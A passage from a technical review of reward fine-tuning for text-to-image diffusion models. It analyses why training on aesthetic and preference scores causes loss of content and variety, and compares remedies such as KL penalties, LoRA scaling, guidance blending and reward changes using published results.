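Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the idea. TDPO-R did even better on PickScore when they used leaky ReLU, which lets a small negative signal through, so that hardly any neuron should count as dormant.

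Primacy bias in a critic cannot be a general cause of collapse, because DDPO and DRaFT have no critic and models trained with them also collapse. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a more specific problem within TDPO.

### Which denoising steps should be trained?

The two papers from 2026 make the same criticism of equal credit across steps, but change which steps receive the reward. *Do Less, Achieve More* introduces AdaScope, which is added to existing methods and limits training to a middle stretch of the denoising process. Training starts when the predicted picture's CLIP similarity to the prompt begins to change steadily, and stops when the predicted reward levels off. On average, this stretch ran from about the 5th step to the 32nd.

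Yan and colleagues argue that the earliest steps are too noisy to be credited for the final score, and that training the last steps encourages reward hacking because only details can still change. They support this with a proof that successive noisy images become more strongly correlated as denoising proceeds. The proof describes the noise in any well-trained diffusion model, but doesn't cover the effect of training the late steps on a reward.

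Their experiments are more informative. They added AdaScope to four methods and compared each method with and without it at an aesthetic score of 7. Besides DDPO and TDPO, they used DPOK, a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty, and D3PO, which was designed to learn from human preferences without a reward model.

| Method | LPIPS, all steps | LPIPS, AdaScope | ImageReward, all steps | ImageReward, AdaScope |
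|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| DPOK | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| D3PO | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| TDPO | 0.41 | 0.60 | −0.47 | 0.07 |

Diversity rose in all four cases, ImageReward rose in three, and CLIPScore hardly changed. Each pair had the same basic algorithm and final score, so this is fairly good evidence that training fewer steps preserves variety. The evidence that it preserves content is weaker, because most of the ImageReward improvements were small.

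The comparison does not show that AdaScope chose the right steps, because a random selection of the same size might have worked equally well. Yan and colleagues tested several fixed stretches of steps, but they compared how well each one raised the reward and did not report how much content or variety survived. The most direct test of their claim would be to train DDPO on the late steps alone and see whether its pictures collapse at a lower score. DRaFT-1 resembles that experiment, and its pictures do collapse, but it differs from DDPO in too many other ways to establish whether the claim is true.

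*Explore or Converge?* describes SGPO, which divides denoising into three stages and gives each its own reward. In the first stage, the model earns reward for moving away from the initial noise. In the middle stage, it receives the usual final score plus an exploration bonus that depends on CLIP similarity to the prompt. In the last stage, it loses reward as its predicted picture moves away from the original model's picture for the same prompt.

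At an aesthetic score of about 6, SGPO had an ImageReward of 1.00 and an LPIPS diversity of 0.65, both better than DDPO's. But this is weak evidence that the order of denoising causes collapse. SGPO's middle stage uses the prompt, and its last stage uses pictures that already show the right subject. The aesthetic score uses neither, so SGPO might protect content simply because it has a better reward.

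Yan and colleagues tested the stages separately, but with PickScore as the reward. Adding the last-stage term to the other two raised CLIPScore from 0.241 to 0.244. The change is tiny, but it suggests that any gain in alignment came from staying close to the original model.

### Discounting the early steps

Kang and colleagues' test of early credit is simpler because it changes only the discount factor γ. SQDF takes a noisy image, removes one step of noise, predicts the finished picture and follows the gradient of that picture's score. If t is the number of steps left, SQDF multiplies the reward by γᵗ⁻¹. With 50 steps and γ = 0.9, the last step has a weight of 1, the tenth from last has 0.39, and the first has 0.006.

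Without the discount (γ = 1), the model eventually reached a higher aesthetic score, but alignment and diversity dropped significantly. Among 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, a larger γ also gave a higher aesthetic score but less alignment and diversity. Kang and colleagues conclude that the discount improves credit assignment and limits the harm from inaccurate predictions at the noisy early steps.

Two things weaken that conclusion. Kang and colleagues plot these results over the course of training, so the runs with a larger γ had also gone further in raising the aesthetic score. Some of their extra losses may reflect that higher score. The discount also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. At each step, SQDF minimises

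−γᵗ⁻¹ · r + α · KL

so shrinking the reward has much the same effect as strengthening the penalty. At the first step, with γ = 0.9, the penalty is about 175 times as strong relative to the reward as it would be without the discount. The early steps may therefore do less damage because the penalty holds them close to the original model, and not because they receive more accurate credit. Raising α at the early steps while leaving γ at 1 would help to separate the two explanations.

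The discount also conflicts with AdaScope's account of the late steps. With γ = 0.9, the last 18 of 50 steps carry 85% of the total reward weight. If AdaScope's sampler also takes 50 steps, AdaScope usually skips those 18. Yet both methods appear to preserve variety, so training the late steps probably isn't always harmful.

AdaScope and SQDF both train the first five steps very little, since AdaScope usually skips them and SQDF's discount gives them almost no weight. But DRaFT-1 doesn't train those steps directly either, and its pictures still collapse. This may be because the steps share weights, so training the last step also changes the early ones. SQDF's penalty limits that change directly, while plain DRaFT-1 has nothing comparable.

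## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the pictures deteriorate. This saves computing time but gives up any further improvement. Someone also has to choose when to stop, and the aesthetic score doesn't help because it keeps rising even as the pictures get worse. Lee and colleagues tried to stop their DDPO and DRaFT runs in time, but some had already lost much of their prompt alignment. A held-out scorer that takes the prompt as input is a better guide.

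### Turning the fine-tuning down

With LoRA, developers can also weaken the change after training has finished. A tuned layer computes Wx + BAx, and LoRA scaling replaces this with

Wx + s·BAx

where s = 0 gives the reference model and s = 1 the fully tuned one. A single training run supplies the whole range, and users can adjust s when they generate pictures.

Clark and colleagues found that LoRA scaling worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. They trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check whether the gains carried over. The test put the KL penalty at a disadvantage because they computed it only at the last denoising step, when little except fine detail can still change. HPSv2 and PickScore both take the prompt as input and come from OpenCLIP, so the ranking of the three remedies may not hold for the LAION score.

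Jena and colleagues offer a reason why scaling might act like a penalty. Suppose that the training loss near the tuned weights θ* is bowl-shaped, (θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*), where the matrix H describes the curvature. Now add a cost a(θ − θ_ref)ᵀH(θ − θ_ref) for moving away from the reference weights θ_ref. Setting the gradient of the sum to zero gives

θ = (θ* + aθ_ref) / (1 + a)

which is the reference model plus the LoRA change multiplied by 1/(1 + a). A scale of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a penalty with a = 1/3. The argument assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl that extends all the way back to the reference model. A run that is still gaining score while its animals dissolve has not reached the bottom of anything, so for semantic collapse this is a loose analogy.

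Which of the two remedies works better also depends on the reward. Jena and colleagues plotted reward against diversity and found that LoRA scaling tended to beat a KL penalty for models trained on PickScore, while the KL penalty seemed to do better for HPSv2. Clark and colleagues found the opposite order for HPSv2, but they measured transfer to another scorer, not diversity.

### Charging for distance from the reference model

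A KL penalty acts during training, so it can change which pictures the model learns to make. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, added one to policy-gradient fine-tuning. Nobody can compute the probability of a finished picture, so they penalised each denoising step and added up the penalties. Each step draws from a Gaussian of fixed width σₜ, so its penalty is simply

‖ μ(xₜ) − μ_ref(xₜ) ‖² / 2σₜ²

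where μ and μ_ref are the centres of the tuned and reference models' distributions. To save computation, they left one term out of the exact gradient. The missing term accounts for how an early step changes the noisy images that later steps receive, and so the penalties that those steps incur.

One experiment compared training with and without the penalty on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit". Without it, the model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, the pictures scored well on both the reward, ImageReward, and the LAION predictor, which was not part of the reward. In a larger run with the penalty, on 104 prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the LAION score barely changed, from 5.39 to 5.43. These results show that a penalised model can improve on one score without harming another, but not that the penalty prevents collapse when the LAION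 score itself is the reward.

In Yan and colleagues' experiments, at a LAION score of 7, DPOK's pictures were slightly more varied than DDPO's but had a lower ImageReward. DPOK's penalty seems to have helped preserve variety a little at that score, but not content, though differences this small could be chance.

A KL penalty takes a lot of computation to tune because nobody knows the right strength in advance, and each strength needs its own training run. Jena and colleagues tried eight settings, from 0.1 to 50. Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, for a total of 256 GPU-hours per combination of image model and reward. The results did not carry over between models. With PickScore as the reward, Stable Diffusion XL produced high-quality pictures at a setting of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down at the larger values. The breakdown suggests that training became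 unstable, since a heavier penalty should keep a model closer to its starting point.

Because they used DRaFT-1, the gradient of their penalty passed through only the last denoising step, as it did for Clark and colleagues. So the best-known unfavourable results for KL penalties in reward backpropagation come from penalties that did not act directly on the early steps.

### Penalising the path and penalising the picture

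Even a penalty on every step may not lead to the ideal solution, p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z(c), which researchers call the tilted distribution. The summed penalty can exceed the penalty on finished pictures because it also counts differences in the route through the noise, even when the finished pictures are the same.

The starting noise x_T causes a further problem. Fine-tuning normally leaves its distribution alone and changes only what the model does with it. For one prompt, the best model under the path penalty then produces picture x₀ with probability

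E[ p_ref(x₀|x_T) · exp(r(x₀)/α) / Z(x_T) ]

where the average runs over starting noises. This equals the tilted distribution if Z(x_T) is the same for every starting noise, but in general it isn't.

Suppose the reference model draws photos and paintings equally often, paintings score one point higher, and α = 0.5. The tilted distribution then contains 88% paintings. The path penalty also gives 88% if every starting noise leads to a photo half the time and to a painting half the time. But if half of the starting noises always lead to a photo and the other half always lead to a painting, the best model still draws 50% paintings, because turning a photo into a painting would require a step that the reference model never takes, at an infinite penalty. The reward, the strength of the penalty and the reference model's mix of pictures are the same in both cases.

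Adjoint matching, a method for flow models that Kang and colleagues cite as aiming at the tilted distribution, avoids this problem by training with "memoryless" noise. It adds so much fresh noise during sampling that the finished picture no longer depends on the starting noise, which makes Z(x_T) constant. The usual random sampler for Stable Diffusion is already nearly memoryless, because its noise schedule leaves almost nothing of the picture at the noisy end. The problem should therefore be small for DPOK and larger for samplers that add little noise. In the example, it also moves the model too little, which is the safer direction of error. It explains why a given α can have unexpected effects, but it does not explain collapse.

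### Leaving the early steps to the reference model

Jena and colleagues argue that LoRA scaling and KL penalties are both too indiscriminate. The early denoising steps determine which of many possible pictures will emerge, and the late steps add detail, so a remedy for lost diversity should hold the early steps more tightly. Their method, annealed importance guidance (AIG), blends the two models' outputs while the sampler runs:

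γ(t) · (reference output) + (1 − γ(t)) · (tuned output)

The weight γ falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, so the reference model sets the picture's layout and the tuned model finishes it. Like LoRA scaling, AIG needs no further training, and users can choose the schedule. But it must run both networks whenever they are blended, which can nearly double the computation per picture.

AIG gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than LoRA scaling or a KL penalty on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL. The margin was clear with PickScore as the reward and smaller with HPSv2. One diversity measure was recall, which is how much of the reference model's range of pictures the tuned model still covers. Another compared only how widely the two sets were spread, so a uniform change of style would not count as lost diversity.

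In a study with more than 1,500 votes, 36 participants preferred AIG to plain DRaFT for diversity and quality, and saw no loss of prompt alignment. The study did not include LoRA scaling or a KL penalty, so it shows only that AIG is better than no remedy.

AIG's design seems rather well suited to preventing semantic collapse, although Jena and colleagues did not train on an aesthetic score. If the reference model has already drawn a recognisable wolf when the tuned model takes over, the tuned model has fewer steps in which to erase it. But the tuned model can't take over too late, since Clark and colleagues' tuned weights needed at least 10 to 20 steps to change the pictures substantially. AIG also depends on a high-scoring picture lying close to whatever the reference model has begun. Jena and colleagues say this is usually true for style but may not be for changes such as the number of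 objects, and AIG did not improve alignment much.

### Penalising only the suspicious pictures

A uniform penalty also holds back pictures that deserve their high scores. He, Ye and colleagues (*GARDO*, 2025) penalise only pictures whose scores look untrustworthy. For each picture, they compute the share of the batch that it beats on the reward, then subtract its average share on two other scorers, ImageReward and the LAION predictor. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the reward, but only 30% on ImageReward and 20% on the LAION predictor, gets a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. They found that penalising about the most suspicious 10% was enough to prevent reward hacking. The two extra scorers are small and add little computing time.

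GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, so that an outdated reference does not hold back progress. It enlarges the training signal for pictures that are both good and unusual, but never reverses the signal's sign, so bad pictures are not rewarded for being different. In a toy problem with several clusters of high-reward points, GARDO found all the clusters, while DDPO barely raised the reward with a strong penalty and collapsed with a weak one. He et al. report that, across several rewards for image models, GARDO reduced reward hacking and increased diversity without slowing training.

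GARDO uses the LAION predictor here as one of its checks, so applying it to aesthetic collapse would mean making the LAION score the reward and ImageReward a check. The first dissolving wolves in a batch should then stand out, because they would rank high on the LAION score and low on ImageReward. The gate would be less useful once most of the batch had dissolved, because it compares pictures only with one another, and even a batch made up entirely of textures would have a best and a worst picture on each scorer.

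Replacing the reference model weakens the protection further. If each stage of training reached its penalised optimum, it would multiply the previous stage's probabilities by exp(r/α). After k stages, the original probabilities would be multiplied by exp(kr/α), which is equivalent to dividing α by k. A series of mild penalties can therefore allow a severe collapse, so GARDO relies on its gate and diversity term to prevent one.

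### SQDF: following the gradient under a penalty

Kang and colleagues kept the KL penalty and changed how the model searches for high scores. Their method, SQDF, combines DRaFT's use of the reward gradient with a penalty that applies throughout the denoising process. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The current model generates pictures, and a store (the replay buffer) keeps the noisy images from every step.
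2. The program draws a noisy image xₜ from the store, and the model removes one step of noise. It writes the result as xₜ₋₁ = μ + σₜε, where ε is random. This form lets a gradient pass through the random draw to μ, and from there to the weights.
3. A consistency model, a network trained to jump from any noise level to a clean image, predicts the finished picture from xₜ₋₁.
4. The aesthetic predictor scores the prediction, and the gradient of the score flows back through that one denoising step. A discount reduces its weight at the noisier steps.
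5. The program adds the penalty for the distance between this step and the reference model's step, and updates the weights.

The gradient never passes through a long chain of steps, so it doesn't explode. Every step can still receive its own gradient and penalty, whereas DRaFT-1 trains only on the last step.

SQDF approximates the value of a half-finished picture with the score of one predicted finished picture. Under a KL penalty, the true value is α · log E[exp(r(x₀)/α)], where E averages over all the ways the reference model might finish the picture. If half of the possible finished pictures would score 5 and half 7, the true value is 6.24 at α = 2, Kang and colleagues' usual setting for the aesthetic score. A prediction that blends the two kinds might score 6, or something quite different if the blend is a blur. A simple formula predicts such blurs at high noise levels, so Kang and colleagues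 use a consistency model instead.

The table compares SQDF with SEIKO on the six new animals. For this test SQDF, like SEIKO, trained on an imitation of the predictor.

| Method | LAION score | ImageReward | HPSv2 | LPIPS | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SEIKO-UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
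| SQDF-UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The two Bootstrap runs reached almost the same aesthetic score, but their ImageReward differed by 2.83 points, and SQDF kept more than twice as much DreamSim diversity as SEIKO. Chance is unlikely to explain the ImageReward gap, since the standard deviation over three runs was 0.64 for SEIKO and 0.08 for SQDF.

Kang and colleagues conclude that SQDF is better than SEIKO even under an identical KL framework. Both methods used the same form of penalty, but its weight, α, was 1 for SQDF and 0.01 for SEIKO. Taken at face value, this made SQDF's penalty 100 times as heavy relative to the reward, and the discount made it heavier still at the early steps. SEIKO's setting came from its official code, so it wasn't a deliberate handicap, but the table doesn't show whether SQDF did better because of better search or a stronger penalty.

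In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues added KL penalties to DRaFT and DDPO and trained each method at three penalty strengths. At most points, SQDF combined higher aesthetic scores with better alignment and diversity. However, the strengths tested for DRaFT covered a narrow range, from 0.03 to 0.04. If DRaFT's gradient reached only the last step, as it normally does in DRaFT-1, penalties at earlier steps could not correct those steps. The evidence therefore favours SQDF as a whole, but part of its advantage may come from which steps the penalty affects.

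Kang and colleagues also removed components one at a time. The full method reached an aesthetic score of 7.87 with a DreamSim diversity of 0.58. Without the consistency model, the figures were 7.10 and 0.62, and without the store of earlier images, they were 8.06 and 0.56. Kang and colleagues credit the store with preserving diversity, but diversity falls as the score rises across these three runs, so the store may only have slowed the rise in score. Drawing high-reward images more often from the store sped up training but reduced alignment and diversity at scores above 7.

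SQDF still reduces variety. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamSim diversity fell by 23%, from 0.75 to 0.58. Training was also slow, at 62 seconds per update on two consumer graphics cards. At that rate, the planned maximum of 2,000 updates would take about 34 hours.

### Searching first, then imitating

Lee and colleagues' method, DAV, alternates between searching for good pictures and training the model. In the search phase, DAV uses the current model to draw several candidates at each denoising step. It moves them along the reward's gradient, if one is available, and then picks among them at random, favouring promising ones. In the training phase, the model learns to reproduce the denoising paths that the search found.

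Imitation penalises omissions in a way that ordinary reward training does not. Suppose the search finds equal numbers of photos and paintings, but the model produces 99% photos. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the model's own pictures, which gives a mismatch of 0.64. This never exceeds 0.69, however rare paintings become. Imitation averages over the pictures the search found, which gives a mismatch of 1.61, and this grows without limit as paintings disappear.

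That protects whatever variety the search finds, but not the original variety. Each search starts from the current model, so perfect imitation over k rounds would again multiply the original probabilities by exp(kr/α). Lee and colleagues therefore also tried DAV-KL, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Method | LAION score | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
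| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAS (search, no training) | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DAV with search | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL with search | 8.66 | 1.14 | 0.58 |

DAV scored higher than DRaFT with far less damage. The extra penalty in DAV-KL lowered the aesthetic score by about one point but improved alignment and variety. The aesthetic score did not rise when Lee and colleagues searched only with the original model instead of repeating the search, or when they replaced the search by giving more weight to high-scoring pictures. They name the computing time for the search as the method's main limitation.

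They also applied DAV to a model that designs DNA sequences, and evaluated it more rigorously than in the image experiments. They trained two copies of the scorer on separate parts of the data, using one as the reward and the other for evaluation. DAV again gave the best balance of reward and diversity. A second LAION predictor, trained on different ratings, would allow a similar check for images, although both predictors would share any faults of the CLIP encoder.

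### Changing the reward

All these methods keep a reward that ignores the prompt and limit what the model does with it. The alternative is to give the model credit for the missing qualities. Clark and colleagues trained a model on the sum

10 · PickScore + 2 · HPSv2 + 0.05 · LAION score

Clark and colleagues chose the weights by looking at samples, because the three scorers' gradients differ greatly in size. A rise of two points in the LAION aesthetic score adds 0.1 to the weighted sum, while a rise of 0.08 in HPSv2, roughly what their best HPSv2 model achieved, adds 0.16. The aesthetic score was therefore a modest part of the total. The tuned model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time. They still scaled the tuned model's LoRA weights down to 0.75 to reduce overfitting.

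The weights in such a sum determine how much content the model will give up for a higher aesthetic score. If an abstract texture scores two points more than a painted wolf on the aesthetic part, the model gains by drawing the texture unless the wolf leads by more on the other parts, after weighting. Each new set of reward weights also needs its own training run. Clark and colleagues avoided these repeated runs by training one set of LoRA weights per reward and adding them in different proportions afterwards. Mixing models trained on PickScore and HPSv2 in this way gave smooth transitions between their styles.

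Diversity terms are harder to get right. Clark and colleagues rewarded differences between pictures in the same batch, using either pixel distance or LPIPS, but neither was satisfactory. To save computation, they compared each picture with only one other, so a batch of 4 supplied two of the six possible pairs. A heavily weighted LPIPS term produced overly stylised pictures, which is unsurprising because a strong style is an easy way to make pictures differ.

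A diversity term alone cannot make a model follow the prompt again. A model that drew a different animal each time, but always the wrong one, would receive the full diversity bonus. A reward for whole sets of pictures, such as the one Passaro and colleagues suggest, has the same limit. It can correct an objective that ignores variety, but another part of the reward or the reference model has to make the pictures match the prompt.

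### Leaving the weights alone

Some methods raise the score without training the image model. Clark and colleagues searched for a better prompt and settled on "A stunning beautiful oil painting of a" followed by the animal's name and "cinematic lighting, golden hour light". Once found, this prompt adds no computation per picture. It still names the animal, and it makes the change of style explicit.

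Another of their baselines generated 16 pictures and kept the one with the highest score. This takes 16 times the computation, but it limits the damage, because selection can make a picture at most 16 times as likely as before. In the earlier worked example, the reference model draws photos 90% of the time (score 5), paintings almost 10% (score 6) and textures 0.01% (score 8). Choosing the best of 16 gives 18.5% photos, 81.3% paintings and 0.16% textures, with an average score of 5.82. A KL penalty with α = 0.5 gives a lower average, 5.51, and 2.4% textures, because the exponential in the KL solution makes the rare textures about 240 times as likely. The limit on selection also prevents large gains in score. If individual wolf pictures vary by about 0.2 around an average of 5.95, the best of 16 would average only about 6.3.

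DOODL, a noise-optimisation method, keeps the model's weights fixed and follows the reward's gradient back to the starting noise, adjusting it until the finished picture scores well. It has to repeat this for every picture, and in Clark and colleagues' version, 20 rounds of adjustment made generation about 60 times slower. Jena and colleagues estimate that DOODL's default settings would need about 775 processor-hours for some 1,600 prompts, or nearly half an hour per prompt, compared with less than 30 minutes for the whole set with AIG. ReNO also optimises the starting noise, but it is much faster because it uses models that generate a picture in one step.

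Keeping the weights fixed doesn't rule out reward hacking, because an optimiser can feed the network noise unlike any used in training. Stable Diffusion's starting noise consists of 16,384 random numbers, which form a vector whose length is almost always close to 128. To control this length, Clark and colleagues rescaled the noise after every adjustment, and ReNO penalises unlikely lengths. But noise of the right length can still contain patterns that random noise would almost never have.

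Search methods such as DAS choose among candidates throughout the denoising process. DAS raised the average score from 5.40 to 7.22 with no measured loss of variety, and ImageReward rose too. These methods must repeat the search for every picture, so they are slower than a fine-tuned model, which generates at normal speed.

### Does a given score require collapse?

Lee and colleagues ran DAS and DRaFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and both reached an average aesthetic score of 7.22, so their other results can be compared directly. DAS had an ImageReward of 1.07 and an LPIPS diversity of 0.65, against 0.19 and 0.46 for DRaFT. By these measures, pictures averaging 7.22 can be as varied as the original model's and match their prompts at least as well, so DRaFT's losses came from how it raised the score.

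The same holds for lower scores. A mixture's average reward is the weighted average of its parts, so mixing DAS's pictures with the original model's can give any average between 5.40 and 7.22. Both sets of pictures still show their animals, so the mixture does too. If only content matters, the range extends to 8.66, the average for DAV-KL with search, whose ImageReward was still 1.14.

These figures do not show that pictures scoring 8 or 9 are beautiful. ImageReward partly measures looks, but neither Kang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report human ratings for their new methods. If the LAION score stops tracking people's taste above the range of ordinary good pictures, the last point or two may not be worth hours of training or a search for every image, and users might not notice if a developer stopped at 7.

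Every method in these experiments that averaged above 7.22 lost some variety, including SQDF and DAV. Some loss must eventually occur, because the LAION score has a single best direction and pictures that reached it would all have the same CLIP embedding. They would also lose the prompt's content, at least as far as CLIP can detect it. The experiments place the score at which this happens above 8.66 for ImageReward, but they don't show how far above, or whether any image model could reach it.

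## Do newer models and prompt-aware rewards escape it?

Nearly all the aesthetic experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which date from 2022, and the LAION predictor doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. A stronger image model, trained on a reward that takes the prompt as input, might keep both its content and its variety. Results from Stable Diffusion XL support this somewhat, since its ImageReward score held steady under DRaFT while that of version 1.5 fell.

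Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 changed both the model and the reward, training newer models on HPSv2.1, PickScore or similar scores rather than on the LAION score alone. The results therefore show how well the combination works, but not how much the model and the reward each contribute.

### Comparing pictures in groups

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that researchers first developed for language models. The image model makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and picture i gets the credit

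Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training then makes the steps behind the above-average pictures more likely and the steps behind the others less likely. *Flow-GRPO* applied this to flow models with groups of 24 pictures. In the same month, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, introduced a similar method for both diffusion and flow models. They start all the pictures in a group from the same noise, because separate starting noises led to reward hacking when they trained video models. They also omit the KL penalty by default, having seen little difference in performance without it. Research on Flow-GRPO has since spread to video, speech and 3D generation, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026).

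Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of how far apart the scores are. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 give credits of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 5.99, 6 and 6.01. Training therefore continues to favour the best picture in a group just as strongly as the pictures become more alike.

### The reward decides what suffers

The experiments in *Flow-GRPO* used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model from 2024. Training it on PickScore without a KL penalty raised its LAION score from 5.39 to 6.15 and its ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.24. However, the pictures converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical results for the same prompt. With a KL penalty, the model reached almost the same PickScore (23.3 against 23.4) and kept its variety, though training took longer. The paper shows these differences in variety only through sample pictures and does not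 measure diversity.

Another reward used an object detector to check whether each picture contained the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, following the GenEval benchmark. Training raised the model's GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%, with or without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, ImageReward fell from 0.87 to 0.44, and DeQA, a measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. This is the reverse of semantic collapse, because the model drew the right objects but drew them badly. With the penalty, DeQA fell only to 4.01.

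### A stronger model can have more to lose

HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input, so training on it should improve or at least preserve prompt alignment. Whether it does seems to depend on how good the model already is. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the much newer FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of another model, Janus-Pro, on HPSv2. They measured consistency with the prompt on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some general knowledge, with GPT-4o as the judge.

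| Model | Source | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Xue and colleagues | GenEval | 0.421 | 0.521 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Xue and colleagues | GenEval | 0.659 | 0.561 |
| Janus-Pro, 1 billion parameters | Hong and colleagues | WISE consistency | 0.242 | 0.296 |
| Janus-Pro, 7 billion parameters | Hong and colleagues | WISE consistency | 0.434 | 0.416 |

In both studies the weaker model gained and the stronger one lost. A likely reason is that these scores partly reward matching the prompt, which a weak model can easily improve at. A strong model already draws most of what the score can detect, so the easiest way to raise its score further is to make the images look better. Two pairs of models are not much evidence, and the drop for the larger Janus-Pro is small, but the results count against the idea that a newer model is safe because it is better.

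Held-out preference scores did not reflect the loss. FLUX.1-dev's PickScore rose slightly, from 0.224 to 0.230, while its GenEval score fell ten points. The LAION results also call for caution, because several of those experiments rely on ImageReward to show that content survived. However, their animal prompts were so short that they contained few details to lose.

Xue and colleagues noticed that training with HPSv2.1 as the only reward tended to produce unnatural, "oily" pictures, so they added CLIP similarity to the prompt as a second reward. Because the two scores have different scales, they computed the group credit separately for each and added the results. On FLUX.1-dev, GenEval then rose to 0.687, above its starting value, and the HPSv2.1 score ended at 0.343 instead of 0.372.

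### Preference mode collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed measurements of lost variety in a newer model, reported in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They call a model's convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures "preference mode collapse". To measure it, they wrote DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts divided equally among four aspects of a picture.

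| Aspect | What the prompts vary | What the score measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Age, ethnicity, gender and features of a person in a portrait | Average similarity of all the faces, according to a face-recognition network | Lower |
| Style | 27 styles of art | Estimated share of a collection of real paintings that the pictures come closest to, relative to the share for other real paintings | Higher |
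| Layout | Kind of object, and number from two to five | How little the objects' positions overlap between pictures for the same prompt | Higher |
| Tone | 18 terms for saturation, contrast and brightness | Sum of the standard deviations of those three properties | Higher |

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with their own method, D²-Align, and with three existing ones, DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO. They ran each method with HPSv2.1 alone as the reward, and again with HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity together.

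| Reward | Method | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before training | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| HPSv2.1 | DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| HPSv2.1 | Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| HPSv2.1 | SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
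| HPSv2.1 | D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| HPSv2.1 + CLIP | DanceGRPO | 0.333 | 0.581 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| HPSv2.1 + CLIP | Flow-GRPO | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| HPSv2.1 + CLIP | SRPO | 0.310 | 0.659 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| HPSv2.1 + CLIP | D²-Align | 0.314 | 0.660 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

Trained with HPSv2.1 alone, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO lost variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO did worst, keeping only a quarter of its original style coverage, while its ImageReward score rose slightly from 1.67 to 1.70.

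Much of what Chen and colleagues present as a loss of diversity is also a loss of content. The identity, style and tone prompts specify different things, so a model that produces similar pictures for them hasn't fully followed the prompts. Only the layout score compares repeated attempts at one prompt. The samples include nearly identical faces for people described differently, and the usual bright look where the prompt specified "black and white". The tuned models also drew the wrong number of sandwiches and failed to draw some well-known characters, such as Iron Man.

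The identity, style and tone scores measure how widely the pictures differ, but not whether each picture matches its prompt. A model that painted Baroque scenes for "Cubism" and Cubist ones for "Baroque" would score the same as one that got both right. GenEval partly covers this gap, and its score also fell.

Adding CLIP similarity to the reward made the faces as varied as before training, but style coverage stayed 26% below the original for Flow-GRPO and 40% below for DanceGRPO. Chen and colleagues' DanceGRPO run also contradicts Xue and colleagues, who found that the same combination improved GenEval. Even the CLIP score fell in this run, from 0.315 to 0.286, although it was part of the reward. Chen and colleagues may have evaluated with a different version of CLIP from the one they used in training, or the run may have reproduced the method poorly. Either way, it is weak evidence that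 adding CLIP fails.

This study also includes human judgements of variety, which the LAION experiments lacked. Twenty people looked at 80 sets of pictures from the five models and chose the one that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. However, Xue and colleagues report that human artists preferred pictures from their tuned FLUX model to those from the original. Both findings can be true, because someone who judges pictures one prompt at a time may not notice that they all look alike.

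### Correcting the direction of the reward

D²-Align starts from an observation about glossy pictures. When Chen and colleagues added "realistic" to the prompt of such a picture, its HPSv2.1 score fell to a level closer to human judgement. HPSv2.1 works by comparing the image's embedding with the prompt's, so they looked for a general adjustment to the prompt embedding, e. They learn a single vector, b, and replace e with

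e₋ + 1.5(e₊ − e₋)

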